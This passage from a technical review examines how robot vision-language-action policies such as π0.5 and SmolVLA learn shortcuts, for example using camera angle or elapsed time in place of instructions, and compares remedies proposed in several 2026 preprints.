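$$\bar{I}(p,z) = \frac{2I(p,z)}{H(p)+H(z)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

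where $C$ adds up the entropies of viewpoint and position within each collection. With one viewpoint and one position per collection, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally likely viewpoints and four positions in each, $C$ is 8 and the result is one third.

The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always identifies the collection. Diversity helps because the collection no longer determines the position. Four positions remain possible, and the policy needs the instruction or the object itself to choose among them.

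The paper also gives an upper limit that falls to zero when the collections fully overlap. This is too optimistic, because the formula counts a viewpoint as shared even if one collection hardly ever uses it. Suppose both collections contain the same two viewpoints and the same two positions, but one collection uses the first of each 99% of the time and the other uses the second of each just as often. The formula gives a limit of 0, but the actual value is about 0.86. A few shared examples may therefore leave most of the correlation in place.

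#### Experiments with camera angles

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on LIBERO tasks in which one range of camera angles always came with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. All three went from complete failure to some success when the training ranges were wider or the gap between them was smaller. But when the team gave each task its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, dropped to zero because the viewpoint had become a better clue to the task.

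They also fine-tuned π0 on a real AgileX arm. A left-hand camera recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, and a right-hand camera recorded 20 with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table each time. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often took the wrong bag. The team then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. Success rose to 75%, and the raters no longer saw shortcut behaviour, although none of the new recordings showed the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. The experiment had only ten trials per condition, and the team did not compare the result with adding the same number of demonstrations of the original kind.

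### Reaching for where the object used to be

A policy that uses its instruction may still ignore where the object is. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another, five of their six policies almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position. This result alone does not show whether the arm went there because of the scene or the instruction, since both were associated with that position. To separate the two, the researchers left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, one that had been somewhere else in the demonstrations of its own task.

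OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved the arm to the location for the scene's original task, so the new instruction had little effect. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the instruction by moving the arm to a memorised location, where the requested object had been in its training demonstrations. Training had rewarded this as much as locating the object, because both methods led to the same place.

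π0.5 did still locate the moved object in its camera image. Zhang and colleagues looked at attention, which determines how much one part of the network draws on another. After fine-tuning, attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, but close to average in π0. Attention alone doesn't show that a policy uses the information, so they also cut connections inside the network.

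An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. The image features can combine with the object's name to mark where the object is, and the action expert then reads those features. The action expert can also read the instruction directly. The team blocked one route at a time.

| Connection blocked | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Instruction to image features | 0 |
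| Instruction to action expert | 64 |

The route through the image was therefore guiding some movements, while the direct route was sending the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict.

The team's remedy, pathway-separated guidance, changes the velocity at each step of flow matching. If $v_g$ is the change in velocity due to the image route and $v_d$ the change due to the direct route, the policy uses

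$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

The method needs no retraining. On the suite where the problem was most severe, it raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the network did not reliably connect with the right object.

### Robots that count by the clock

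Some tasks, such as moving a cube three times and then pressing a button, require memory because the robot sees much the same scene before each move. In the preprint *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied a policy built on π0.5 that remembers 32 timestamped frames, spaced evenly over the time elapsed so far.

In simulation, the policy completed 47 of 50 such tasks. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, the policy completed only 16, usually because it pressed the button too early. The pauses did no harm if the frames recorded during them were kept out of memory, so the interruption itself was not the problem.

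The demonstrations proceeded at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed moves in 89% of cases. To test whether the policy used this cue, Zhang and An multiplied the time stamps by 1.5 without adding any pause. The robot's successes fell to 18 of 50, and it pressed too early in every failure. When they halved the time stamps, the robot repeated the move too often.

A policy trained without time stamps still completed only 21 of 50 tasks with pauses, because the frames of a pause take up room in memory. If the robot works for 450 steps and pauses for 200, about ten of the 32 remembered frames show the pause. Adding pauses to the training demonstrations didn't solve the problem either, and it made the policy worse at counting.

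A memory that advanced only when something in the scene changed worked better. On a similar task in which the robot sometimes grasped at empty air, this memory raised success from 13 to 43 out of 50. But the software that detected the changes used information from the simulator that a real robot may not have.

### Whether pretraining protects against shortcuts

Pretraining affects whether robot arms follow instructions, but not in a simple way. In the preprint *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several policies on the same two LIBERO tasks, giving each task its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. The last column shows how often the arm attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction.

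| Policy | Success, usual angles | Success, swapped angles | Wrong task, swapped angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA, action expert not pretrained | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

Models trained on the same data thus behaved very differently. In a second simulator, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task when its action expert was pretrained, but always did when the action expert started from random weights. This is good evidence that pretraining on robot data can help, but π0 and π0.5 also had pretrained action experts and still followed the misleading cue. A strong vision-language model was not enough either, since the policy built on Qwen2.5-VL, the one with the best general benchmark scores, often took the shortcut.

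SmolVLA avoided the wrong task but succeeded at the right one only 10% of the time. Although it resisted the influence of camera angles, it was still swayed by other cues. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction, they found that SmolVLA followed the scene instead.

π0.5 is the most informative case. Its developers pretrained it on web data and robot data together, and it handled moved objects better than π0. Zhang and colleagues found that its ability to connect a name with a moved object was already present before fine-tuning on LIBERO, whereas π0 had lost this ability by then. Yet two tasks with different camera angles were enough to make π0.5 ignore its instructions completely. Pretraining can preserve a useful ability without ensuring that the policy uses it after narrow fine-tuning.

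Size alone is also a poor guide to a robot dataset's value. Xing and colleagues point out that π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics make little use of Open X-Embodiment and rely instead on collections that hold some factors fixed and vary others systematically. This fits their theory, but these policies also differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

### Comparing the remedies

Liu and colleagues changed the training data in three ways. They inserted distracting objects into images from the wrist camera without changing the correct action, wrote more detailed instructions, and added clips of random or failed movements labelled with what the robot actually did. In tests of π0.5 on a real arm, each change alone raised success on 50 pick-and-place cases from 42% to between 52% and 56%, and all three together raised it to 84%. Ordinary image noise and dropout raised it to only 44%, so making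 training harder in general does not explain the improvement. The clips cannot teach a skill that nobody recorded, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp.

Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, needs no new data. During training, a small extra network learns to identify the task from the visual features, while those features are adjusted to make this harder. The task becomes harder to infer reliably from the image, so the policy learns to rely more on the instruction. The method requires a task label for every demonstration, and the team chose how strongly to apply it partly by success on the swapped combinations, which a developer would not normally have. With π0.5 on LIBERO, it failed for one of three random seeds.

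Another approach removes the camera view that carries the misleading cue. A method called AC-VLA drops the wrist camera's images while the gripper is closed. Gerigk and colleagues object that permanently discarding an input also removes information that other tasks may need.

A score that measured only resistance to distraction would reward a policy for ignoring its camera. Liu and colleagues therefore combine two quantities. $R$ measures how much the policy's action changes when it should stay the same, and $S$ measures how much of a required change it makes. Their score,

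$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)},$$

is zero for a policy that ignores the input, because $S$ is then zero. For visual changes, their training raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62.

Xu and colleagues first pretrain the action expert on images and movements, with the instruction hidden and the vision-language model frozen. They then add the instruction and train both models together. By their inequality, this does not increase the benefit of using language, which is still at most $H(c \mid x)$. But the policy has already learned most of what it can from images, so using the instruction becomes one of the main ways left to lower the loss.

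| Remedy | Policy and robot | Test | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third object seen by both cameras (Xing and colleagues) | π0, real AgileX arm | Swapped cameras | 20% | 75% |
| Artificial views from the other camera (Xing and colleagues) | π0, real AgileX arm | Swapped cameras | 20% | 55% |
| Perturbed training data (Liu and colleagues) | π0.5, real arm | Varied pick-and-place | 42% | 84% |
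| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | SmolVLA, real ALOHA robot | Swapped cup colours and backgrounds | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | π0.5, simulated arm | Swapped camera angles | 0% | 28% |
| Separate action pretraining (Xu and colleagues) | Their own policy, simulated UR5 arm | Unfamiliar objects | 56% | 84% |
| Pathway-separated guidance (Zhang and colleagues) | π0.5, simulated arm | Moved objects | 16.6% | 40.8% |

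These rows come from different tests, so the remedies can't be ranked from them. The real-robot experiments are also small. Gerigk and colleagues trained one copy of each policy for theirs, and no real-robot result in the table covers more than a few tabletop tasks.

In tests on a real arm, Xu and colleagues' policy picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5. The two policies differ in their pretraining data and in how they represent movements, so the simulated comparison in the table is better evidence for separate pretraining.

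A method that fixes one shortcut may leave the other in place. Xu and colleagues reported that their policy did better than π0.5 both with changed instructions and with moved objects. When Zhang and colleagues tested the policy, it did about as well as π0.5 with changed instructions (30.9% against 29.6%) but worse with moved objects (18.8% against 31.7%). Xu and colleagues had also seen a similar trade-off in LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between instructions and actions. LangForce did better than π0.5 when they asked for a different object, but worse when they moved the object and kept the instruction the same.
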